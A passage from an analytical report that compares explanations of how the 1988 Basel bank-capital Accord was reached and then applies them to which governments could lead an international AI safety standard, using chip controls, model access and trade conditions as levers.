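1. The debt crisis gave American politicians a problem at home. Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, and the banks said this would cost them business abroad.
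2. An international rule would ease the problem by moving income from Japanese to American commercial banks.
3. Japan did better under the existing rules, so it would not have accepted the new one freely.
4. The United States used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping the existing rules.
5. Japan accepted the new rule because it was better than what remained.

They call this redistributive cooperation. Both governments agree to the rule, but one would have preferred that nobody had proposed it. The table shows how this can happen, using made-up figures for banks' yearly profits in billions of dollars.

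| | American banks | Japanese banks | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules, American market open | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Common rule, American market open | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Different rules, American market closed to Japanese banks | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Japanese banks get 10 without the common rule, 7 with it, and 5 if Washington closes its market to them. Japan therefore refuses the rule if Washington cannot close its market and accepts it if Washington can. The rule gains American banks only 2, so they could not fully compensate Japanese banks for their loss of 3 out of that gain.

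Japan also has to believe the threat. In the table, American banks earn 5 if Washington closes the market and 4 under the old rules, so Washington would have a reason to carry out the threat. If Japan could retaliate and cut that 5 to 3, Washington would do better to leave the market open, and Japan could safely refuse.

The table counts only profits. Suppose stronger banks also saved each country 4 a year in the expected cost of bank failures. The common rule would then be worth 10 to the United States and 11 to Japan, and Japan would accept it without any threat. Given the profits in the table, Kapstein's explanation works if Japan valued the extra safety at more than 3, and Oatley and Nabors's works if Japan valued it at less.

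Tamura and Chey disagree about whether the Ministry of Finance wanted stricter rules. Tamura's account suggests that the ministry valued the safety, while Chey's supports Oatley and Nabors. Neither account rules out outside pressure, because a ministry that wanted stricter rules could still have needed help against its own banks.

The evidence that Washington made the threat is thin, since nobody has named the banks whose licences it supposedly delayed. American efforts against money laundering also show how hard it can be to use market power in this way. Simmons describes a 1988 law that required the Treasury to negotiate for foreign banks to record cash deposits over $10,000. If a bank refused, the president could shut it out of the American clearing system, through which banks settle payments with each other. This threat achieved little. The Treasury opposed it, and there were fears that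 other countries would retaliate against American banks or build alternatives to the system.

Pressure on Japan in 1987 may have been more effective. Money launderers can use banks almost anywhere, while the capital talks concerned one country's largest banks. Britain was also on the American side, so a Japanese bank shut out of New York could not count on replacing that business in London. The threat may therefore have depended on Britain as well as the United States. Losing the American market would have been costly for a large foreign bank, but Simmons reports that in the mid-1990s the 25 biggest held only about 5.6% of their assets there.

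Blom accepts that the threat of exclusion brought Japan into the negotiations but doubts that the Americans got what they wanted. In a footnote, he writes that off-the-record interviews from the 1990s contradict Oatley and Nabors's account of American success in pushing regulatory costs onto competitors. He does not name the interviewees or report what they said, so the footnote alone is weak evidence.

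The interviews may also contradict only part of the argument. American politicians could have tried and failed to shift costs to Japanese banks, in which case Oatley and Nabors would be right about the motive. But if the new rule cost Japanese banks little, Japan had less reason to resist it, and the Americans had less need to impose it. Blom thinks US domestic politics mattered a great deal, but that other countries did not simply defer to American wishes.

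### Copying the leading financial centre

Simmons agrees that the Accord was not a bargain among equals, but she gives coercion a smaller role. Her argument covers financial rules in general.

1. The American market is so large that American regulators set rules for domestic reasons and do not withdraw them when other countries refuse to follow.
2. A new American rule changes what banks and companies elsewhere can earn, which gives their governments a reason to copy it or to do the opposite.
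3. Refusal abroad may harm the United States. The greater the harm, the more pressure American regulators will put on other governments.
4. A rule therefore spreads through business incentives where copying pays, and through political pressure where copying does not pay but refusal does serious harm. Otherwise it hardly spreads.

She illustrates the four possible combinations with four kinds of financial rule.

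| | Other countries gain by copying | Other countries gain by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal does the United States serious harm | **Bank capital.** Countries copy for business reasons, and an international body provides information and technical help | **Money laundering.** Countries change their laws under political pressure, and an international body monitors and punishes them |
| Refusal does little harm | **Accounts of companies that sell shares.** Companies and countries copy without much help from any international body | **Information about securities fraud.** Regulators have little reason to adopt a common rule |

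The accounting case shows how copying can happen without pressure. The SEC required any company listed on an American exchange to report under American accounting rules. Daimler-Benz made a profit of DM615 million in 1993 under German rules, but a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones. The SEC did not need to persuade the German government to change its law, because companies that wanted American investors would adapt on their own.

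Money laundering is the opposite case, because a country that sells bank secrecy can charge more for it when other countries become stricter. In 1989, industrial countries therefore created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and publicly criticises them. For several years Turkey was the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, and it changed its laws after the group imposed sanctions.

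Simmons admits that securities fraud fits her explanation least well. She expected little common action, but by the end of 1997 American regulators had made more than ninety agreements with foreign regulators to share information. She concludes that she probably underestimated the harm caused by foreign refusal to cooperate.

She puts bank capital in the top left cell because weak foreign banks could damage American ones and because other countries benefited from adopting the standard. Outsiders find it hard to judge how safe a bank is, and a recognised capital ratio reassures them. She quotes the governor of Australia's central bank, who said in 1995 that banks outside the standard might look like "somewhat inferior institutions".

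Copying pays only if the better reputation is worth at least what it costs. At the funding costs in the earlier examples, a bank that raised its capital from 4 to 8 would break even if its other lenders accepted about 0.43 percentage points less interest, or if it won enough new business to make up any shortfall. Simmons notes that beyond some ratio, extra capital costs more than the extra safety is worth.

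The Accord's spread beyond the Group of Ten supports Simmons's explanation. In a 1994 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, all 129 countries questioned had some capital requirement, and 92% reported using risk weights similar to Basel's. Simmons acknowledges that the figures may be exaggerated. Quillin also finds that the standard spread without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes similar motives among poorer countries in later years. Their large banks and regulators wanted a good reputation with foreign investors and supervisors, and their politicians wanted foreign capital.

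Some states had less choice about adopting the standard. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand included capital targets in their economic programmes when they sought help from the International Monetary Fund after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. In Indonesia, meeting the target was estimated to cost nearly 15% of national income. Simmons thinks market pressure mattered far more than the IMF's conditions, but the two are hard to separate when a government badly needs a loan.

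Japan in 1987 is a more serious problem for her argument. Nine Japanese banks already had top credit ratings despite reporting little capital, so lenders gave them little reason to copy the American standard.

Access to New York and London could have given the other states a different reason to agree. Simmons treats this access as a market incentive, which puts her close to Oatley and Nabors. It is a market incentive if American regulators require the same ratio from every bank that wants to open an office, since each bank can decide whether the office is worth the cost. But regulators who hold up Japanese licences until Tokyo agrees to negotiate are applying political pressure. Japanese banks' fear of losing access does not show which of the two they expected.

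She is also wrong about the American side, tracing the new capital rules to the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders. Congress ordered minimum capital levels in 1983 because of the Latin American debt crisis, and bankers complained in 1987 that savings institutions did not have to meet the US–UK standard. The mistake has little effect on her argument, which does not depend on why the Americans acted.

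Simmons's assumption that American regulators act first and do not retreat matters more. But in 1986 they put aside their own proposal to write one with the Bank of England, and they delayed final action on it until other countries had joined. They also accepted changes they had first opposed. Simmons could reply that the United States set minimum ratios in 1985 and kept them whatever others did, but that is true only of the simple ratio, and other countries adopted the risk-weighted one.

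It is also hard to tell in advance which cell of the table a rule belongs in. Simmons acknowledges that nobody can easily measure how much harm the United States would suffer if other countries ignored the Basel standard. If the only sign of serious harm is pressure from Washington, the table cannot predict when that pressure will come. Bank capital is one of her better cases, because regulators can at least measure how much American banks have lent to foreign ones.

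### A regulator with no acceptable rule at home

The political scientist David Andrew Singer, in a 2004 article and a 2007 book, focused more on why a regulator would want an international rule at all. Blom says the book explains the Accord by regulators' need to balance stability against international competitiveness. Singer's argument has five steps.

1. A regulator wants to keep legislators from intervening in its work.
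2. Legislators are likely to intervene if they think banks are unsafe or if home banks lose too much business to foreign ones.
3. The regulator's win-set is the range of domestic rules that avoids both complaints.
4. A banking crisis makes legislators demand stricter rules, and stronger foreign competition makes banks less able to bear them, so both shrink the win-set.
5. When no domestic rule satisfies both sides, the regulator seeks an international one, which lets it be strict without putting home banks at a disadvantage.

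Suppose foreign banks hold capital of 3%, and each extra point of capital adds 0.10 percentage points to the rate a bank must charge on loans, as in the earlier example. If borrowers will pay an American bank up to 0.35 percentage points more than a foreign one, the bank can bear a requirement of 6.5%. If new foreign competitors reduce that to 0.20 points, it can bear only 5%. The table shows how the win-set changes with conditions, using made-up figures for what Congress will accept.

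| | Lowest ratio Congress accepts | Highest ratio banks can bear | Win-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debt crisis | 4% | 6.5% | 4% to 6.5% |
| After the debt crisis | 5.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| After foreign competition increases | 5.5% | 5% | Empty |
| Same rule for foreign banks | 5.5% | No limit from foreign competition | 5.5% or more |

The two pressures leave the regulator with no choice where it once had a wide one, even though neither the law nor the regulator's concern for safety has changed. A common rule restores the choice by removing the gap in capital costs, although banks could still lose customers to lenders outside the rule, such as investors in commercial paper.

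Singer's argument fits the American record only with some adjustment. US regulators set minimum capital ratios in 1985 without any international agreement, so the win-set then still contained a domestic rule they could adopt. The argument therefore works best if the win-set became empty in 1986, when the regulators proposed to count guarantees as well. They abandoned that proposal in the autumn, which is consistent with an empty win-set but also with a simpler explanation, that the British offered a well-designed system.

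The argument also does not fit the events of 1983 well. The regulators' own plan that year did not include an international agreement. Congress intervened and told them to seek one, so the idea came at least partly from legislators. Singer's supporters could answer that an empty win-set leads to this kind of intervention. Later events support them better. The Federal Reserve continued the negotiations for four more years. According to Blom, an official told an interviewer in 1992 that Congress was not much involved in them, so the Federal Reserve must have had its own reasons to continue.

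The Bank of England is a clearer case, because it could more easily count British banks' promises to buy unsold notes if banks in other countries had to follow the same rule.

Singer's argument explains less about governments that did not ask for an international rule. Japanese voters had little reason to worry about banks that the state would rescue, and the ministry could satisfy the banks by counting 70% of their hidden reserves as capital. The ministry therefore had a wide choice of domestic rules and no need to approach other countries, and it was the Americans who approached Japan. This does not explain why the ministry then gave up a rule that its banks liked.

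### When the agreement came

More than three years passed between the American law of November 1983 and the US–UK agreement. The domestic bargain that Oatley and Nabors describe existed by the end of 1983, and the United States already had the world's most important financial market, so neither can explain the delay. Oatley and Nabors's argument fits the timing better if the growth of Japanese lending in the mid-1980s gave American banks more to gain from a common rule.

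Kapstein can explain the delay with the technical work regulators did between 1984 and 1986, and Singer can explain it with foreign competition and the growth of guarantees. These changes happened at the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more.

The timing counts against copying as an explanation of the first stage. The American minimums took effect in April 1985, and the other members of the Basel Committee did not adopt them over the next twenty months. Japan's guidelines of May 1986 came closest, but they let banks count most of their gains on shares as capital. Once Britain reached an agreement with the United States, the Committee produced a draft within a year. Banks' reputations are unlikely to have changed so quickly. Governments had a more immediate reason to take part, because any that stayed away would have no say in the rules.

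Officials whom Blom interviewed in 1992 described the US–UK agreement as a strong incentive for other members of the Group of Ten to overcome their reluctance. Blom also thinks the two countries threatened, not always subtly, to close their markets to banks from countries with different standards. Governments may have joined to avoid exclusion, to win exceptions for their own banks, or both.

Members of the European Community had another reason to agree, because a worldwide standard that conflicted with their planned capital rule would have caused trouble for their banks. Blom reports that the legal scholar Joseph Norton gave the European project much of the credit and saw the US–UK agreement as a catalyst, but Blom thinks Norton underestimated the agreement. The Community's work explains why its members were ready to discuss capital, but the Committee took up the subject seriously only after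 the US and UK had agreed on a text.

### The concession on hidden reserves

The Japanese bargain is hard to reconcile with Simmons's claim that once the leading centre has acted, any later negotiations are "merely splitting hairs". The concession on gains on shares raised the capital ratio of the Japanese bank in the earlier example from 4% to 7.6%, so such a bank had to raise very little new capital instead of a great deal.

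The concession also fits poorly with Oatley and Nabors's explanation, though it does not refute it. Suppose it raised Japanese banks' profits under the common rule from 7 to 9 and lowered American banks' profits from 6 to 5. The United States would still gain 1 over the old rules. Japan would still prefer the old rules, which gave it 10, so Washington would still need some threat. But if Washington could really have closed its market, it could have insisted on the original terms, because Japan would have preferred 7 to the 5 it would get if shut out. The size of the concession suggests that closing the market would have hurt the Americans too much, or that they needed an agreement quickly.

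Kapstein can explain the concession more easily, because the Basel Committee needed every member's agreement, including Japan's. But the need for unanimity does not show that the members had a common purpose, since Japan could also have used its veto to protect its banks.

Singer's argument fits if American regulators mainly needed an agreement they could defend at home. A published 8% minimum for everyone would answer the complaint that foreign banks faced no similar requirement, even if Japanese banks could meet it with gains on shares. American bankers might have seen through this, since they wanted Japanese banks to lose their cost advantage. But the regulators may have judged a partial reduction better than none.

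### Who bore the costs

The Accord does not seem to have moved income from Japanese to American banks at first, if that was its purpose. By Wagster's uncertain estimate, the negotiations benefited Japanese banks' shareholders, and a common ratio did not remove those banks' advantage in the cost of equity. This is consistent with what Blom's interviewees apparently said about American success.

However, the answer depends on what the Accord is compared with. By 1986 American regulators were planning to count guarantees whatever other countries did. This adds a case to the made-up payoffs in which only the United States tightens its rules, leaving American banks with 3 and Japanese banks with 11. Compared with that case, the common rule, which gives them 6 and 7, improves the American position by 3 rather than 2. American banks could have been worse off than before the debt crisis and still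 better off than they would have been without the Accord. This would be hard to see in share prices, because investors may already have expected stricter American rules.

The fall in Japanese share prices after 1990 imposed large costs on Japanese banks, but it is weak evidence of a deliberate transfer. In 1987 the banks and the ministry expected to meet the rule comfortably. American negotiators had warned that share prices were volatile, but they did so to argue against counting gains on shares as capital, and excluding those gains would have protected Japanese banks from the later shortage.

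The cost to governments outside the OECD is easier to identify, because most of them received the 100% risk weight without a vote. Simmons comes closest to describing this when she writes that foreign regulators may have had no meaningful part in decisions that changed their position. A rule can benefit every member of the Committee and still shift costs to countries outside it, so Kapstein could be right about the members, and Oatley and Nabors could be right that international rules redistribute income.

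### Why securities firms were different

The failure of the securities talks does little to distinguish the four explanations, because each can account for it. The regulators disagreed about the risk of hedged portfolios, so they lacked the shared knowledge that Kapstein thought necessary. American securities firms wanted lower requirements at home more than higher ones abroad, so American politicians had no costs to shift. London gained by keeping its requirements low, which put the rule in one of the two cells where Simmons expects no voluntary copying. The SEC could still satisfy Congress and its firms with a domestic rule, so its win-set was not empty.

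Some of the explanations look stronger than others when we compare the securities talks with those on bank capital. Bank regulators also disagreed about important facts, including whether gains on shares were a reliable cushion, but they agreed to count 45% of those gains as capital and kept talking. Disagreement among experts therefore doesn't fully explain why the securities regulators failed. They also had less reason to compromise.

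Simmons's reputation argument has a similar problem. Large American securities firms held many times the required capital, partly to attract customers. If a strict rule had attracted customers to a financial centre in the same way, British regulators should have wanted to copy the SEC's. Instead they defended a much lower requirement, and Britain had attracted many foreign firms. Simmons could reply that customers cared about the capital a firm held, not the official minimum. But banks could also hold more capital than the law required, so this reply would weaken her explanation of why governments copied the bank rule.

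The SEC regulated access to the largest stock market in the world and still could not change British rules, so the size of the American market was not enough. Somebody in the United States also had to want a foreign rule change badly enough to press for it or offer concessions. In 1986 American banks and an act of Congress gave the Federal Reserve a reason to do so. In 1992 the SEC had less reason to press Britain because it could answer many of its firms' complaints by changing its own rule.

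## AI: which two states could lead, and what they could withhold

The securities talks suggest that two governments hoping to set an AI safety standard would need something to withhold, a reason to withhold it, and roughly compatible ideas about what to ask for.

The United States is the obvious first choice, because most of the companies that train the most capable AI models are American. Its partner could be Britain, China or the European Union. The comparisons with the Basel Accord below are original to this report.

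### The United States and Britain

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to examine advanced AI models in late 2023. The two institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and later that year they published joint tests of new models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

The two bodies have since grown apart. The American one is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget. It had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research.

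The British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more money but cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This became a practical problem in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to the Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit published as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, this was because the US administration had told both companies to hold their models back until American authorities judged them secure.

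Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that his government had secured a reversal. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access has resumed for at least one company. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported in early December that AISI had tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The model took 5 hours and 18 minutes to solve a cyberattack test that the institute had planned to use for several months.

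The Bank of England was in a stronger position in 1987 than Britain is on AI today. It supervised a financial centre where American banks wanted to do business, so each side had something the other needed. Britain now depends on Washington for early access to American models. It does have experienced testers and, according to the Reuters report *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* in The Business Times, the world's third-largest AI market. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in London. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. But Google is American and could move DeepMind's work elsewhere, and other developers might release their models later in Britain than in other countries.

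The two governments' broader technology agreement, the Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025, has not gone well either. In this informal memorandum, they agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI research, and promised to develop AI standards together. The deal stalled almost at once over trade, as Kirkwood (2026) recounts in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. Talks resumed in February 2026, but the governments still disagree about Britain's tax on digital services and its online safety rules. A defence partnership that Britain announced in September 2026 is meant to speed up the delivery of military AI, so it does little for a safety standard.

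A more basic obstacle is that, of the two governments, only Britain's wants an international standard. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

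Britain has had more success with Canada. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) reproduces a joint statement in which the two governments agree to work on compatible AI security standards and to identify areas for common international standards. Their work could produce a good draft standard, as the Bank of England had risk weights ready before the Americans wanted them. But Britain and Canada cannot put much pressure on American or Chinese developers.

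### The United States and China

The White House and the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Both quoted passages describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise another exchange in or by November, but neither mentions a common standard.

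On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest start, but the Basel Committee also began by comparing its members' methods, in the early 1980s.

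Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither article reports that the two sides exchanged testing methods. By early December, the two governments had publicly agreed on a principle and an alert system but not on any rule for developers.

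Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

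An agreement between the United States and China would work differently from the one in 1987, when two like-minded states, the United States and the United Kingdom, settled a text before pressing Japan, the main competitor. China is the competitor in AI, so starting with it would be like the United States negotiating with Japan first, without the United Kingdom.

If the United States and China applied the same safety rule, American developers could no longer object that it would give Chinese companies the lead. A third country would also find it hard to attract developers with laxer rules, since few of the leading companies are based anywhere else. Two like-minded states, by contrast, would still have to persuade or force their main rival to join.

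Washington and Beijing would have difficulty trusting each other to enforce an AI safety standard. Other countries could tolerate Japan's cosmetic compliance with the Accord because a bank with too little real capital mostly endangers its own creditors and deposit insurer. If a government secretly let its developers ignore a safety rule, they might gain a lead that the other side considers a military threat. Washington and Beijing would therefore probably want to inspect data centres or track chips, which nobody had to do for bank capital.

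The United States also has less left to threaten China with. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. Washington could offer to relax its controls in return for safety rules. Rob Wiblin argues in 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls and action against smuggling would improve the American position in any treaty talks. That is plausible for the next few years, because relief from the controls is worth more when chips are scarce. But scarcity also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would eventually reduce the value of the offer.

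So far the administration has not linked chip sales to safety. Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That timetable depends on the chips' age, not on anything China does about its developers.

### The United States and the European Union

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, fining companies, and restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal.

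This power is the closest to the one American regulators allegedly used when they delayed Japanese banks' licences. The Commission can use it against any developer that wants European customers, wherever it is based. A developer may also find it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model. It would then adapt without any change in its own country's law, as Daimler-Benz did with American accounting rules.

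The power has two limits. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, which costs it revenue but also deprives European companies of the model. It can also use a model internally for months before selling it. The Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so the Commission has much less control over what happens in a laboratory in California. That matters if the danger comes partly from developers using their own models to build more capable ones. A bank could not hide its foreign lending from its home supervisor in the same way, because lending was its business.

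American retaliation is a further risk. Kirkwood describes a White House memorandum that warned of investigations and tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations "discriminate" against American companies. The administration has also threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes. If the Commission ordered an American developer to withdraw a model, the administration might well treat the order as discrimination too. The Americans and the British did not face this risk in 1987, because they were complaining about a third country's banks.

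If the United States and the European Union did agree, they would control access to most of the leading developers and to two of the three largest economies. They would also control some of the supply chain for chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on them. But the United States has no federal safety law to align with Europe's. Congress would have to pass one, and the president opposes writing one.

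### What each lever can do

Governments now have more to withhold than bank regulators did in 1987, and the table lists the main options.

| What a government can refuse | Who controls it | What others can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, through export licences, along with the countries that make the chips and the machines for them | Buy older chips, smuggle newer ones, or spend years building an industry |
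| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies, and the governments of countries with data centres | Rent from a provider outside the controls |
| The most capable models | The United States, for American developers | Use open-weight models |
| Customers | Each government, in its own territory | Sell elsewhere, or use the model internally |

The US government has shown that it can withhold models quickly. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a system of "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only.

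An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A government cannot recall such a model after its release. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the overall lag between open-weight and closed models at about four months.

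A country that loses access to the best American models therefore falls about half a year behind, if it is willing to rely on open ones. That delay can matter a great deal to a government trying to find its own security flaws before attackers do, but it is probably too short to make most governments accept a rule they dislike. Japanese banks faced a harsher prospect in 1987 because they had no close substitute for the New York market.

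Open weights also make it harder to pressure developers by cutting off their customers. A government can forbid companies on its territory to use an unapproved model, and large companies would mostly obey, but it would struggle to stop individuals or criminals from downloading one. Developers that give their models away lose less revenue when a market closes, though many want to sell cloud services or win business customers.

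Chips are a better way to influence these developers, because training a model takes large numbers of them. But chip controls can only limit a developer's computing power. They do not make the developer test its models, and a developer short of chips may do less testing so that it can do more training.

### Whether developers want equal rules

Much of what an AI developer gives up for safety is time rather than capital. Suppose a company delays a model for three months to fix a safety problem while its nearest competitor continues at the same pace. The figures below are made up.

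| Lead before the delay | Lead if it delays alone | Lead if both delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 1 month behind | 2 months |

A company with a large lead can be careful on its own, but a company with a small lead would lose it. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy follows this reasoning. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it might not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the regulator's dilemma inside a company, since Anthropic can set a strict rule for itself but no longer expects to keep it if others are close behind.

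In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, according to the Office of US Rep. Whitesides. A bill summarised by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. Competition authorities might otherwise treat such coordination as collusion.

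At least on paper, this is stronger support for common rules than American banks ever gave. The bankers wanted others to share a burden they already bore. AI developers face few binding federal rules, and many of them say they would accept some if everybody else had to. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes their tolerance for oversight as unclear, and the accord their chief executives signed with Trump in September relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits. The leading companies may also favor a slower race because they are ahead.

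No government wants to act on the complaint the way the Federal Reserve acted on the banks' complaint. The Trump administration's priority is to protect the American lead. Bessent said in November that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

With chip controls, the administration can try to slow Chinese developers down instead of asking them to accept the same rules as American ones. American regulators in 1987 had no comparable way to make it harder for Japanese banks to raise deposits. If the controls kept Chinese developers several years behind, American developers could follow a strict domestic rule without losing their lead and would not need an international one.

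AISI's figures suggest the lead is much smaller than that. If only American developers had to delay every release by three months, and the open-weight developers kept their pace, a gap of four to seven months would shrink to one to four months. A six-month delay would leave the Americans somewhere between one month ahead and two months behind. This probably overstates the loss, because followers learn from what the leaders release and might slow down too. AISI also measured only cyber skills. Still, a government that requires long delays at home has a good reason to want China to require them as well.

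### Whether anything resembles the 1983 Act

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on advanced AI comparable to the 1983 Act, which combined domestic rules with a duty to seek agreement abroad. It did have three serious bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

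- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

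These bills would do the domestic half of what Congress did in 1983. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to negotiate with other countries, though their comparison is too short to rule one out. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, did cover international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The president could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A few Republican senators have pressed for action on AI, but 80,000 Hours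 thinks an override would be difficult without weakening the bill considerably.

Congress did not need to override a veto in 1983 because it attached bank regulation to the IMF money. Legislators could try the same with bills the government needs to function, which 80,000 Hours lists among the ways around a veto. Lau and colleagues report a push to put stricter chip export controls into the annual defence bill. Those controls would give Washington more to bargain with, but they would not require American officials to bargain for a safety standard.

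As in 1983, members of Congress have reason to worry about what voters think. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Meanwhile the executive has begun to regulate AI without a statute. The White House decides when companies may release powerful models, and it has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This gives American officials a domestic system of sorts, but it could be fragile. A developer that sued might win, as the Bellaire bank did against the Comptroller, though developers have little reason to sue while they need the administration's goodwill. Foreign governments also have reason to be cautious, because a president can drop a system that rests on his own decisions.

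### Making access depend on safety rules

The proposals closest to the 1987 threats would make trade depend on safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out a detailed version. It proposes an international organisation that would certify whole countries, rather than companies, as having adequate oversight of AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The idea comes partly from the Financial Action Task Force's work on money laundering.

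How well this works depends on which states start it. Suppose a country's companies earn 10 a year from exporting goods made with AI, their customers are spread around the world in proportion to each economy's size, and the required oversight would cost 3.5 a year. The shares of world output below are approximate.

| Founding members | Share of world output | Yearly loss if shut out | Does the country join? |
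|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% | 2.7 | No |
| United States and Britain | 30% | 3.0 | No |
| United States and European Union | 44% | 4.4 | Yes |
| United States and China | 44% | 4.4 | Yes |

Britain matters less in the market for goods made with AI than London did in banking in 1987, so it adds little to a threat of this kind. Each country that joins increases the pressure on those still outside, and a pair that falls just short might succeed after persuading a few more to join. Real countries trade more with their neighbours than the example assumes, so a founding pair would have the most influence over its closest trading partners.

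An import ban would be difficult to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether an unapproved model designed a machine part or wrote the software in a car. Countries could also retaliate, and the founders would have to agree on what counts as adequate oversight before they could exclude anyone.

The United States came close to making access to advanced chips conditional in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule capping exports to most countries. Governments could raise their caps by reaching agreements with Washington, and data centre operators could qualify for more chips by meeting security requirements. The conditions were mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion to China, but officials could have added safety testing later. In May 2025, before the caps took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

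*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a coalition led by the two rivals, the United States and China. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. The proposal takes the problem of trust seriously, but it asks for far more than the Basel Committee, which left its members' banks free to grow as long as they raised capital to match. Scher and his colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

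The November 2026 chip rule could become the basis for something more modest. Washington now decides whether to license shipments to five countries, and it could ask their governments for safety rules as well as controls on Chinese customers. But the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. If Washington added safety conditions and kept that exemption, Singapore's data centre companies would have to meet them while their American competitors in the same city would not. Governments could reasonably object, since the United States demanded a level playing field in banking.

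## AI: what a shared safety standard would measure

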